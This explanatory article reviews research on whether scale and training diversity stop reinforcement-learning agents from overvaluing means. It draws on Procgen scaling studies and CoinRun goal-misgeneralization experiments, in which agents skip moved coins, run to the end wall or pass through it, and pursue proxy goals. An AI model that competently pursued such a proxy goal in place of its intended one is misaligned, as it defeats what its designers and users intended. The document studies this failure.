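# Do larger networks and more varied training data keep learned value confined to the contexts where it holds?

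## How an agent learns to value a means, and what it takes to confine that value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a maze, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The agent has to learn from experience which actions lead to reward, because nobody labels the right action at each step, and the reward often comes long after the action that led to it.

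Many agents therefore learn a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward the agent can expect from a given situation. Reward and value often differ. If only winning a chess game is rewarded, capturing the queen brings no reward, but the position after the capture has a high value because a win usually follows. A thing has *instrumental value* when it is valuable only because it leads to something else that brings reward. The standard example is a key that opens a treasure chest. Saying that an agent values the key means only that its estimate of future reward rises when a key is available.

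Once every chest is open, another key is worth nothing, so an accurate forecast of reward would not rise when the agent sees one. Researchers disagree about whether larger networks and more varied training will produce forecasts that are accurate in this way, or whether agents will go on valuing the key regardless. The disagreement depends on how the key came to have value.

### How reward reaches the key

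Take a tiny game with a fixed course. The agent sees a key, then holds it, then opens a chest, which pays 1 and ends the game. All value estimates start at 0. After each step, a common learning rule moves the estimate for the situation just left part of the way towards what came next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has left, s′ is the one it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1.

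In the first game, the estimate for "sees a key" stays at 0 because the estimate for the next situation, "holds a key", is still 0. Opening the chest then raises "holds a key" to 0.5. In the second game, "sees a key" moves halfway towards that 0.5, to 0.25, and "holds a key" rises to 0.75. After the third game the estimates are 0.5 and 0.875, and with more games both approach 1. Only opening the chest gives a reward, but that reward has raised the estimates for both earlier situations.

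This version keeps a table with one entry per situation, so updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Real games have far too many situations for a table. An agent that plays from screen images may never see the same image twice, so it computes value with a neural network, which uses the same adjustable weights for every situation. The network turns the image into internal signals, or features, and combines them into a forecast. If one feature responds to keys and training in one maze raises its weight, the forecast rises in every maze that contains a key.

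Such sharing lets an agent cope with a *level* (one generated layout of a game or maze) that it has never seen, but it can also lead the agent to value keys where they are useless. Whether it does depends on the kind of feature the network has learned. A *context-free feature* adds the same value wherever a thing appears, while a *context-gated feature* adds value only when a further condition holds.

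### Three keys and ten chests

Suppose each chest gives a reward of 1 and uses up one key, and the agent has time to reach everything. Here, a key's value is the reward it adds, given the keys the agent already holds. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so every key is worth 1. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first three keys the agent collects are worth 1 each and the other seven are worth nothing.

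A network might learn a context-free rule, "a key is worth 1", or a gated rule, "a key is worth 1 if the agent holds fewer keys than there are chests left".

| Level | Key collected | True worth | Context-free rule | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 1st to 3rd | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 1st to 3rd | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 4th to 10th | 0 each | 1 each | 0 each |

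The table shows the case where the agent gathers keys before opening any chests, but the gated rule holds in any order because opening a chest lowers both counts by one. On the first level, both rules are right. An agent trained only on such levels could hold either rule, and we couldn't tell which from its scores on them. On the second level, under the context-free rule the keys are worth 10 in total, but they can earn only 3.

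That error reduces the agent's return if the agent acts on it. If each surplus key takes 10 steps to fetch, fetching seven of them delays the remaining chests by 70 steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes 70 steps later counts for about half as much (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). If there is a time limit, the agent may also run out of time to open some chests.

### Capacity, coverage and bias

Three questions follow from the example, and they apply to every case in which an agent might overvalue a means.

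The network needs enough capacity to represent the gated rule. A forecast that adds a fixed amount per key and a fixed amount per chest cannot represent it, because one more key always adds the same amount, however few chests remain. For an agent that holds k keys, with c chests left and no more keys to find, the true figure is the smaller of k and c, which equals k − max(0, k − c). A single standard network unit, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, can compute the second term. The gate therefore takes little capacity, but getting the two counts from the pixels of a screen takes more, and a small network might well fall short there.

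*Coverage.* Training data can distinguish the context-free rule from the gated one only if they include situations where the two give different forecasts. Write the forecast as k + w·max(0, k − c), where k is the number of keys held, c is the number of chests left, and w is a weight set by training. The context-free rule has w = 0 and the gated rule has w = −1. If the agent never holds more keys than there are chests left, the second term is always zero and every w gives the same forecasts, however many levels the agent trains on. A single situation with ten keys and three chests left determines w, because 10 + 7w has to equal 3. This toy case is easier than a real one because the network is given exactly the right unit. A real network could fit one odd level in many other ways, for instance by memorising its layout.

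*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's weights that do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the network and the training method, and partly on chance, such as the random initial weights. One such bias is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to find simple solutions before complex ones that fit equally well. There may also be a range of rules between two extremes. In a game of monsters and shields, the paper describes goals that range from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present.

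A network too small to represent the gated rule will not learn it from any data. Even when the network is large enough, the data provide no basis for preferring one rule over the other if both are right on every example.

### When a means takes the place of the goal

An agent that gathers keys for their own sake has, in effect, a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. A *proxy goal* leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not outside it. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. An agent that expertly navigates a new maze to fetch useless keys fits this definition, but one that bumps into the walls does not, because it has lost its skill.

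*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies cases such as an agent that kept collecting more keys than it needed, and gives a formal test for goal misgeneralization. The test compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward function and averages over the candidates. The second treats it as a "device", a fixed program that pursues nothing. If reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

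Langosco and colleagues checked the test in a small grid world, scoring each explanation by its negative log-probability, where lower means a better fit. A policy that walked to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as a goal-seeker and 30 as a device. A policy that had memorised one route and then moved at random scored 72 as a goal-seeker and 69 as a device, so the test correctly classed it as a failure of skill. They acknowledge that the method becomes unworkable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they define goal-directedness formally but leave open what counts as low reward.

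Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including language models that never went through reinforcement learning. Their definition also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour. An agent whose network cannot compare keys with chests probably doesn't meet that requirement, so it would have a capability problem rather than goal misgeneralization.

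*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines how much harm a misplaced value can do in a related case, where the reward function itself includes some of the value of a means. This can happen when engineers infer a reward function from human choices, since people often choose things for what they lead to. In the paper's example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through a means with a reward of −1, and reaches an end with a large positive reward, then starts waiting again.

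If the large sum is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or nearly 1 per step. Suppose the reward function wrongly assigns 5 to the means. An agent that stays there then collects 5 per step under the faulty reward function, compared with about 1 for going round, but its true reward is a loss of 1 per step, and no policy does worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, however slight, leads to this result if the sum is large enough and the wait is long enough.

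The key maze is a milder case because surplus keys run out. A wrong forecast is also easier to correct than a wrong reward, because further training on levels with too many keys would lower the forecast, whereas further training with a faulty reward would keep reinforcing the mistake.

### What "more diverse training" can mean

People who recommend more diverse training data may have any of three things in mind.

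More varied training data may mean more levels from one generator. *Procedural generation* uses an algorithm to make a practically unlimited number of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which an algorithm varies the layout, graphics and placement of objects. An agent cannot get through endless new levels by memorising a few. But a generator varies only what its designers let it vary. If it always places two chests for every key, an agent can learn as little about surplus keys from the hundred-thousandth level as from the first.

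Langosco and colleagues, who built most of their test cases from Procgen games, concluded that the variety already in those games did not prevent goal misgeneralization and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They may mean levels that break a correlation, such as a batch in which keys outnumber chests. A *distinguishing level* is one on which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Somebody has to think of the correlation before they can design levels that break it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and kept booking them during it. Its training data could have included any number of dinners but no occasion when a restaurant was the wrong place to meet.

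More varied training data may also mean more kinds of task. An agent that plays many games might meet keys that open chests, keys that do nothing and keys that it should avoid. This variety breaks correlations that nobody has listed, but not those that hold across all the tasks. For example, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that so many real-world tasks call for acquiring resources that training could consistently reinforce it as a goal.

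However, Langosco and colleagues list a sufficiently diverse training environment as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, because without it the agent never learns skills robust enough to pursue a wrong goal in a new environment.

### Two expectations

The hopeful view is that a large network has room to represent both an object and the condition under which it is valuable, and that varied training penalises features that ignore the condition. The network then learns gated features, which respond to the object only when the condition holds. Much of the support for this view comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who call diverse environments "essential to adequately train and evaluate RL agents" and report that larger models learn from less experience and generalise better. They measured scores on new levels from the same generator, so it is an inference that larger networks and varied training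 also keep value well confined.

*Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent trained on CoinRun, a run-and-jump game with a coin at the end of each level, and traces its value function to features that detect coins, enemies and obstacles. It proposes the "diversity hypothesis" that a network usually forms human-interpretable features for the aspects of its training data that vary enough, and only for those, whether they are colours and shapes, whole objects or the rules of the game. CoinRun's level generator shuffles objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. If the hypothesis holds, training on levels that vary the ratio of keys to chests should produce a feature for that ratio. The article calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models rate intermediate states more consistently as means to an end.

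The opposing view is that proxy goals will survive both larger networks and more varied training data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* expects a wider range of tasks to remove many spurious correlations, but not all of them. A more capable model would not adopt the intended goal merely because it understood what its developers wanted, since the training algorithm selects for goals that achieve low training loss and fit its biases, such as a bias towards simplicity. Greater capability could even make the problem worse, because an agent that plans with a faulty model of reward gets better at pursuing the wrong thing as its model of the world improves.

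Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data and note that greater scale often improves robustness in general, but they see no way to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter after training. They list how goal misgeneralization changes with scale among their questions for future work.

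## The Procgen games: what more levels and wider networks improve

The hopeful view rests mainly on two Procgen experiments. In one, the researchers varied the number of levels an agent trained on, and in the other, they varied the width of its network.

### How the test works

Each of the 16 games has its own level generator. The agent receives the screen as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. A PPO agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. In most Procgen agents the two share the layers that process the image.

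The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps, then tested it without further training on levels from the generator's full range. The *generalization gap* is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on new ones. A large gap means the agent learned things about the training levels that don't apply to new ones.

An overvalued object lowers these scores only if the agent acts on the error.

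### More levels

The level-count experiment grew out of work on CoinRun, a game where the agent has to get past saws, enemies and pits, and the only reward is the coin at the end of the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained each agent for 256 million steps, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They compared a small network with three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) with IMPALA, which has 15 layers. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

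| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the larger network did no better on new levels than the small one, but when trained on 4,000 it was more than 17 points ahead. The extra capacity helped only once the training data were varied enough, although the networks also differ in design, so size may not explain the whole difference.

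Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment across all 16 Procgen games with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set passed a certain size. This is odd because larger training sets are usually harder to fit when a network learns from labelled examples. The same pattern had appeared in the 2018 study, in a CoinRun variant with several coins scattered over platforms. The average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.2 with 409,600. The average score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2.

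Both papers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, and an agent learns little from a hard level if it never reaches the reward. Easier levels give it some reward early, and the skills it learns there, such as timing a jump, help it reach the reward on harder ones. A larger set contains more of these easier levels. In eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one hand-picked hard level, and the average score was still zero after 200 million steps. So a lack of easier levels can prevent learning altogether, though this doesn't establish that the curriculum accounts for the whole rise.

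In another experiment, the researchers removed the variety by giving the agent a fixed sequence of levels. It moved to the next level if it succeeded and returned to the first if it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put levels in random order, they found that the agents had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

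### Wider networks

To test the effect of size, Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in each IMPALA layer by 1, 2 or 4. A channel is a learned pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. Each channel takes input from every channel in the previous layer, so doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters, and the widest network had about 16 times as many as the narrowest. The researchers adjusted the learning rate for each width and kept the other settings the same.

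The wider networks needed less experience to learn and, after training on 500 levels, scored higher on new levels. The gains were much larger in some games than in others. The small three-layer network almost completely failed to train, which fits the idea that an agent needs a certain amount of capacity to benefit from varied data.

### What the critic responds to

A better score on new levels suggests that the agent recognises objects instead of remembering layouts. The researchers who proposed the diversity hypothesis checked this inside a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. The agent's value estimate is in effect its chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay. The signals behind this estimate lay in a middle layer of the network. Coins mostly raised the estimate, and saws and enemies mostly lowered it.

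To confirm that the agent used these signals, they edited the network's weights to remove the signal for saws. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. The original agent lost 32.2% of levels to saws when they were invisible, so the edited agent must have had some other way of detecting them.

They then trained new agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers judged whether each agent's features consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value estimate sensibly. By the average of their published ratings, 20% of features passed with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels the agents completed rose from 63% to 99%.

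The value estimate of the agent trained on 100 levels climbed smoothly as it moved through a level, apparently because it had memorised how many steps were left. Its features picked out background objects that have no effect on the game, and it had attached value to those that marked progress through a familiar level. Agents trained on many more levels mostly had features for the objects that mattered. This is direct evidence that variety can stop a critic from valuing irrelevant things, but it isn't strong, because there were two agents for each number of levels, the raters could partly guess that number from the value curves, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear.

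The same researchers found that variety doesn't always have this effect. To get clearer pictures of what the agent's features detect, they retrained it with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects and separately tried adding noise to the images, but neither helped. They suspect that an agent can play CoinRun by spotting a few small patterns of pixels, and suggest that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires. If so, an agent may learn very little from variety it can ignore.

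### Has the size effect held?

Later work mostly confirms that larger networks can do better, but the gain depends on the amount of experience and on the network's design.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks with between 1/64 and 8 times the usual number of parameters on three Procgen games. Game scores rise unevenly with training, so they measured an agent's *intrinsic performance*, I, as the least computation with which any network in the family reaches the same score. For a network with N parameters and E steps of experience, they found approximately

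I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where the remaining symbols are positive constants fitted to the results. A smaller right-hand side means better performance. In a small network the first term stays large however long training goes on. With little experience the second term stays large however big the network is. The formula implies that the best network size grows as a power of the computing budget.

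Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different algorithm in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which used Procgen's StarPilot and Craftax, a generated game with dungeons and enemies. With ten times the computation, it was best to widen the network enough to use about 2.7 times as much computation per frame, and to train on about 3.7 times as many frames. Their largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, against a previous best of 20.6%, though it also trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

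In Craftax, the trend reversed at one intermediate compute budget, where a smaller network beat a larger one. The larger network had been ahead at a lower budget and was ahead again at a higher one. Around the point of the reversal, the agents were learning to enter the dungeon and giving up fighting, which still earned reward but was no longer necessary. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent needs no extra capacity to replace one skill with another, and that the smaller network did better because it saw more frames for the same amount of computation.

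Widening a network can also lower its performance. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on Atari games, widening the whole network hurt about as much as widening only the bottleneck between the image layers and the rest of the network. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found a related weakness in IMPALA, where a single layer after the image layers holds 84% of the parameters at the standard width. They shrank that layer by first averaging each channel over the whole image. Across the 16 Procgen games, their largest network had 35% fewer parameters than the largest IMPALA network and scored 17% higher on new levels.

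Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, reduced the average gap to the maximum score from 0.58 to 0.36. Their best agent had twice the usual width, but it also saw 16 successive frames instead of one and processed them with a different kind of layer, so the effect of width alone is unclear. When they gave a PPO agent of the usual width eight frames and the new layers, it did no better overall and did worse in some games. They suggest that PPO gathers new information too slowly to make use of a more powerful network, and that larger models are more prone to memorising repetitive data.

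Outside Procgen, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) found that widening the network steadily improved performance in a simulated walking task, but with diminishing gains. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) also found that wider networks did better, and notes that earlier researchers mostly enlarged the critic because enlarging the actor lowered performance.

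Wider networks have not made up for a shortage of training levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained networks two to four times the standard width on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, most networks reached about 0.9 on their training levels. On new levels, the best IMPALA network reached 0.527 and the best network with averaging reached 0.674.

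Trumpp and colleagues also examined the critic, which few scaling studies do. In StarPilot, a shooting game, they measured which pixels most affected the actor's choices and which most affected the value estimate. As they raised the image resolution, the actor of the averaging network came to depend on a smaller part of the screen, mainly the agent, nearby enemies and their shots. The critic kept responding to large areas. They consider this natural because value depends on the whole situation. But it means that an agent can play better without its critic responding to a visibly smaller part of the screen.

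Heist, the Procgen game in which an agent finds keys in a maze to open matching coloured locks and steal a gem, seems well suited to testing for misplaced instrumental value. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained Heist agents on 200 levels with a small computing budget. On new levels, the agents succeeded about 29% of the time, compared with about 32% for random play. In a longer run that also used more copies of the game in parallel, the agents' average score was 6.94 on training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, but 3.00 on new levels, compared with 3.15 for random play. These agents had not learned to play new levels, so their failures there are not evidence about whether they overvalue keys.

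### One generator for training and testing

A high score on new levels is good evidence that an agent has learned to respond to the conditions the generator varies. In BigFish, the agent grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one, so whether a fish is food or a danger depends on the agent's size. An agent that went after every fish would soon die, on both training levels and new ones. In Plunder, a marker in the corner of the screen shows the colour of the ships to fire at. To do well in either game, an agent must act differently depending on a condition, and the generator produces situations where that condition holds and situations where it doesn't.

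These games are the best Procgen evidence for the hopeful view, but the evidence is indirect because the general result about width doesn't separate them from the others. Plunder is also the only game where Jesson and Jiang report that their modified agents did worse than the unmodified one. They don't say why, and the reason may have nothing to do with the marker.

More levels don't help with conditions that the generator holds fixed. Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's levels are distinguishing levels, and that an agent with the proxy goal loses an average reward of d on each of them. Its expected score is then p × d lower than that of an equally skilled agent with the intended goal. If p is zero, the two agents have the same expected score on new levels.

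Changing the source of the training levels can matter more than adding more of them. Justesen and colleagues, cited in the 2018 CoinRun study, found that success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for groups of agents that learn from recorded experience. More recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but not on new ones, while adding tasks helped more.

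In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to the end earn the same reward on every level. This means p is zero for the proxy goal of running to the right-hand end.

The value function is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers who analysed the CoinRun agent point out that every level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Any two numbers that sum to 2 give the same forecast whenever the coin and the wall appear together. To find out how the network has divided the value, someone has to show it the coin or the wall alone, as later researchers did when they moved the coin.

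## CoinRun with the coin always at the end

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. Langosco and colleagues' 2022 revision also examined the critic.

The agent used an IMPALA network and trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which is plenty of variety by the standards of the level-count experiments.

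### Running past the coin

The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the right-hand wall.

These accidents are common enough to make the score misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that cycled at random through moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava, so its score doesn't show that it pursues the coin about half the time. When the researchers watched it play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

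Shah and colleagues used a neater control in their replication by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it probably collected coins only by accident. They averaged the results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post about the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) put the published model analysed in *Understanding RL Vision* into levels with moved coins. Like their own agent, it ran past the coin to the end of the level. So an agent can have a recognisable coin feature, play almost perfectly and still not pursue coins.

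### Why varied layouts did not help

Varied layouts make many bad rules fail, but moving right works on every level the generator produces. Variety also made the agent better at reaching the end, because it had to learn to handle whatever obstacles it met.

Diverse training can be a precondition of goal misgeneralization, yet *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) lists an environment that is not diverse enough as one possible cause. CoinRun helps explain how both can be true. Its levels varied in layout, which gave the agent its skill, but the coin was always at the end, which left open whether the agent would learn to pursue the coin or to reach the end of the level.

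An agent that sought out coins would have scored just as well in training, so the lack of levels that separate the two goals doesn't explain why the agent learned to go right instead. Koch and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour a proxy that is simpler than the real goal, easier to predict, or rewarded more often. They think the CoinRun agent learned to go right because that is such a simple pattern of action. They offer the same explanation for a maze game in which the agent learned to go to one corner. In a comment on the blog post, Adam Shimi objected that finding the corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right.

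A proxy can also be a feature other than position, such as color. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the gem" had worked equally well in training, and the agent's built-in biases determined which rule it followed.

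### Putting the coin somewhere else

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, then tested them all with the coin placed randomly in every level. They counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it missed the coin and reached the end.

Even the 2% agent missed the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as the agent that had never seen a moved coin. The rate fell as the share of moved coins rose. Of 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000, so a fairly small number of the right levels did what the other 98,000 could not. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes up the question of rarer counterexamples.)

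The reward at stake was also small. Going by the success rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, an agent that always runs right misses about 41% of moved coins. If moved coins appear in 2% of levels, the agent loses at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the maximum score. This may have been enough partly because failed episodes can be long. Under Cobbe and colleagues' original rules, a level ends only when the agent dies, gets the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. An agent that has run past the coin may therefore spend hundreds of steps at the wall without reward, and all of them go into the training data.

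But Shimi noticed that the agents trained with some moved coins also died or got stuck more often. He guessed that they had learned that going right wasn't always enough, but weren't yet competent at anything more complicated. If he is right, the count of agents that run to the end slightly overstates the improvement, because some of it is one kind of failure replacing another.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way in most levels instead of a long way in a few. They placed it at random within the rightmost part of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. When that part was 20% of the level, the coin could be at the 80%, 90% or 100% mark, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of levels. An agent trained this way handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

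This replication gives the clearest comparison between variety in levels and variety in the coin's position, because the game, the network and the training method stayed the same. Even with a practically unlimited supply of about 100 million levels, the agent learned the proxy goal when the coin was always at the end. A modest change in the coin's position was enough to prevent this.

In the maze game, small changes in position had much less effect. When the cheese the agent was looking for was always in the top right-hand corner during training, the agent went to that corner in the test wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues also trained separate agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. Location remained a proxy for the cheese until the region was large. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*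 (2023) reports that the mazes in its gem experiment, which reused their code, ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. If the cheese mazes were similar and the size is the length of the region's side, a region of size 5 covers 4% of the largest maze and one of size 16 covers 41%.

The layouts of the two games may explain the difference. In CoinRun, the path to the end passes almost every place a coin can be, so an agent that goes right and grabs any coin it sees will do well with coins anywhere, even if it has only seen them in the rightmost 20% of the level. In a maze, the path to the corner misses most squares, so an agent that goes to the corner and only then looks for cheese will often fail. If so, the success with the rightmost 20% doesn't show that the agent lost its tendency to go right, because it may have added a second rule that was enough to pass the test.

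### What the critic valued

All of these results describe where the agent went, so they don't establish how the critic had divided value between the coin and the end wall.

The first attempts to find out were inconclusive. jbkjr and Langosco used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* and found that the coin generally no longer added to the value estimate once it was away from the end. Several features responded to coins, but also to saws or coloured ground. In one run that they followed from start to finish, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far wall than when it came near the coin.

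Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original tools, agreed in a comment that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but questioned the analysis of its features. The model had trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, which also made the test images unfamiliar. The analysis had used the new levels to pick out the most important features, so it could have missed a coin feature that still had some influence. Hilton thought the coin feature probably responded less in the new levels and had less influence when it did respond.

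Koch and colleagues also measured how much a small change in each pixel would change the value estimate. The resulting maps highlighted the end wall and, occasionally, coins, enemies and saws. But they did not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, since even saws sometimes appeared to raise it.

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images. The estimates depended on whether the end of the level was in view, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate nearly all the value with the wall at the end of the level.

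This is the most direct evidence from CoinRun on whether learned value stays confined to the contexts where it holds, and it suggests that it does not. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so seeing the end meant the coin was near. The critic continued to value the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else. The end therefore acted as a context-free feature, even though the critic had been trained on 100,000 varied levels. This isn't quite misplaced instrumental value, because the wall at the end never helped the agent get the coin and was only a reliable sign that the coin was near.

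The network may have made the opposite error with the coin, confining its value too tightly. If Hilton is right that the coin feature responds less when the coin is away from the end of the level, the network tied whatever value the coin had to a condition that didn't matter.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the actor in a CoinRun agent represents the coin. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should hand over control to an expert that could reach moved coins. When given the screen, this program handed over control in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never when there was none. When given only the signals in the actor's second-to-last layer, it did so in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, because it had learned to hand over near ledges, where moved coins often were.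 This suggests that little information about the coin reaches the part of the network that picks the action. They conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which seems too strong, since they examined only one late layer and an earlier one may still detect coins.

### An actor that leaves the wall behind

The agent runs to the end wall, and the critic assigns the highest value to positions there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. The actor had apparently learned to keep moving right rather than to reach the wall.

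This is possible because a PPO agent doesn't consult its critic when it chooses an action. The critic matters only during training, when its estimates help to decide which actions to reinforce. In the simplest version, the training signal for an action is the bracketed term from the learning rule for value estimates:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When A is positive, training makes the action more likely. Suppose the estimate is 8 just before the wall comes into view and 9 just after. These experiments used a γ of 0.999, so A is 0.999 × 9 − 8, or about 0.99, and training reinforces the step that brought the wall into view.

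On the training levels, that step was nearly always a step to the right. The actor therefore learned from the critic's high value for the wall to go right, without needing to recognise the wall. Going through the wall might well have lowered the critic's estimate, and the actor might have learned to stop with further training, but it was not trained during the test.

The actor and critic also need different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic of Procgen agents separate image-processing layers. Compared with the usual shared layers, the critic's held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48%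 less. They argue that an ideal actor needs to distinguish two situations only if they call for different actions. In ordinary CoinRun, a coin at the end of the level calls for the same action as the wall behind it. The actor and critic shared image layers in the agents that ran through the wall, so the two could diverge even without separate layers.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to value in agents with a separate actor and critic. Someone watching ordinary CoinRun would think that the agent valued the coin. After seeing it run past a moved coin, they would think it valued the end of the level, which was true of the critic but not of the actor. Likewise, an agent might keep fetching useless keys even though its critic gives them no value, or leave them alone even though its critic overvalues them. Behaviour should be a better guide in an agent that picks actions by comparing their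 estimated values, because it has no separate actor.

### Did the agent make a mistake?

One could argue that the agent did nothing wrong. Nothing in its training data favoured the coin over the end of the level, and in training it did as well as any coin-seeking agent could have. On this view, if the researchers wanted it to seek the coin, they should have included levels with the coin elsewhere.

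Koch and colleagues accept that expecting the agent to pick out the coin may seem unreasonable. They reply that "precisely this unidentifiability of the true reward" makes the problem hard, and that more complex and realistic environments are likely to contain similar proxies. They compare it with inferring what a person wants from what they do, where many different wishes can fit the same behaviour. They also acknowledge that their experiments prove only that such failures exist, not that they will occur in problems people care about.

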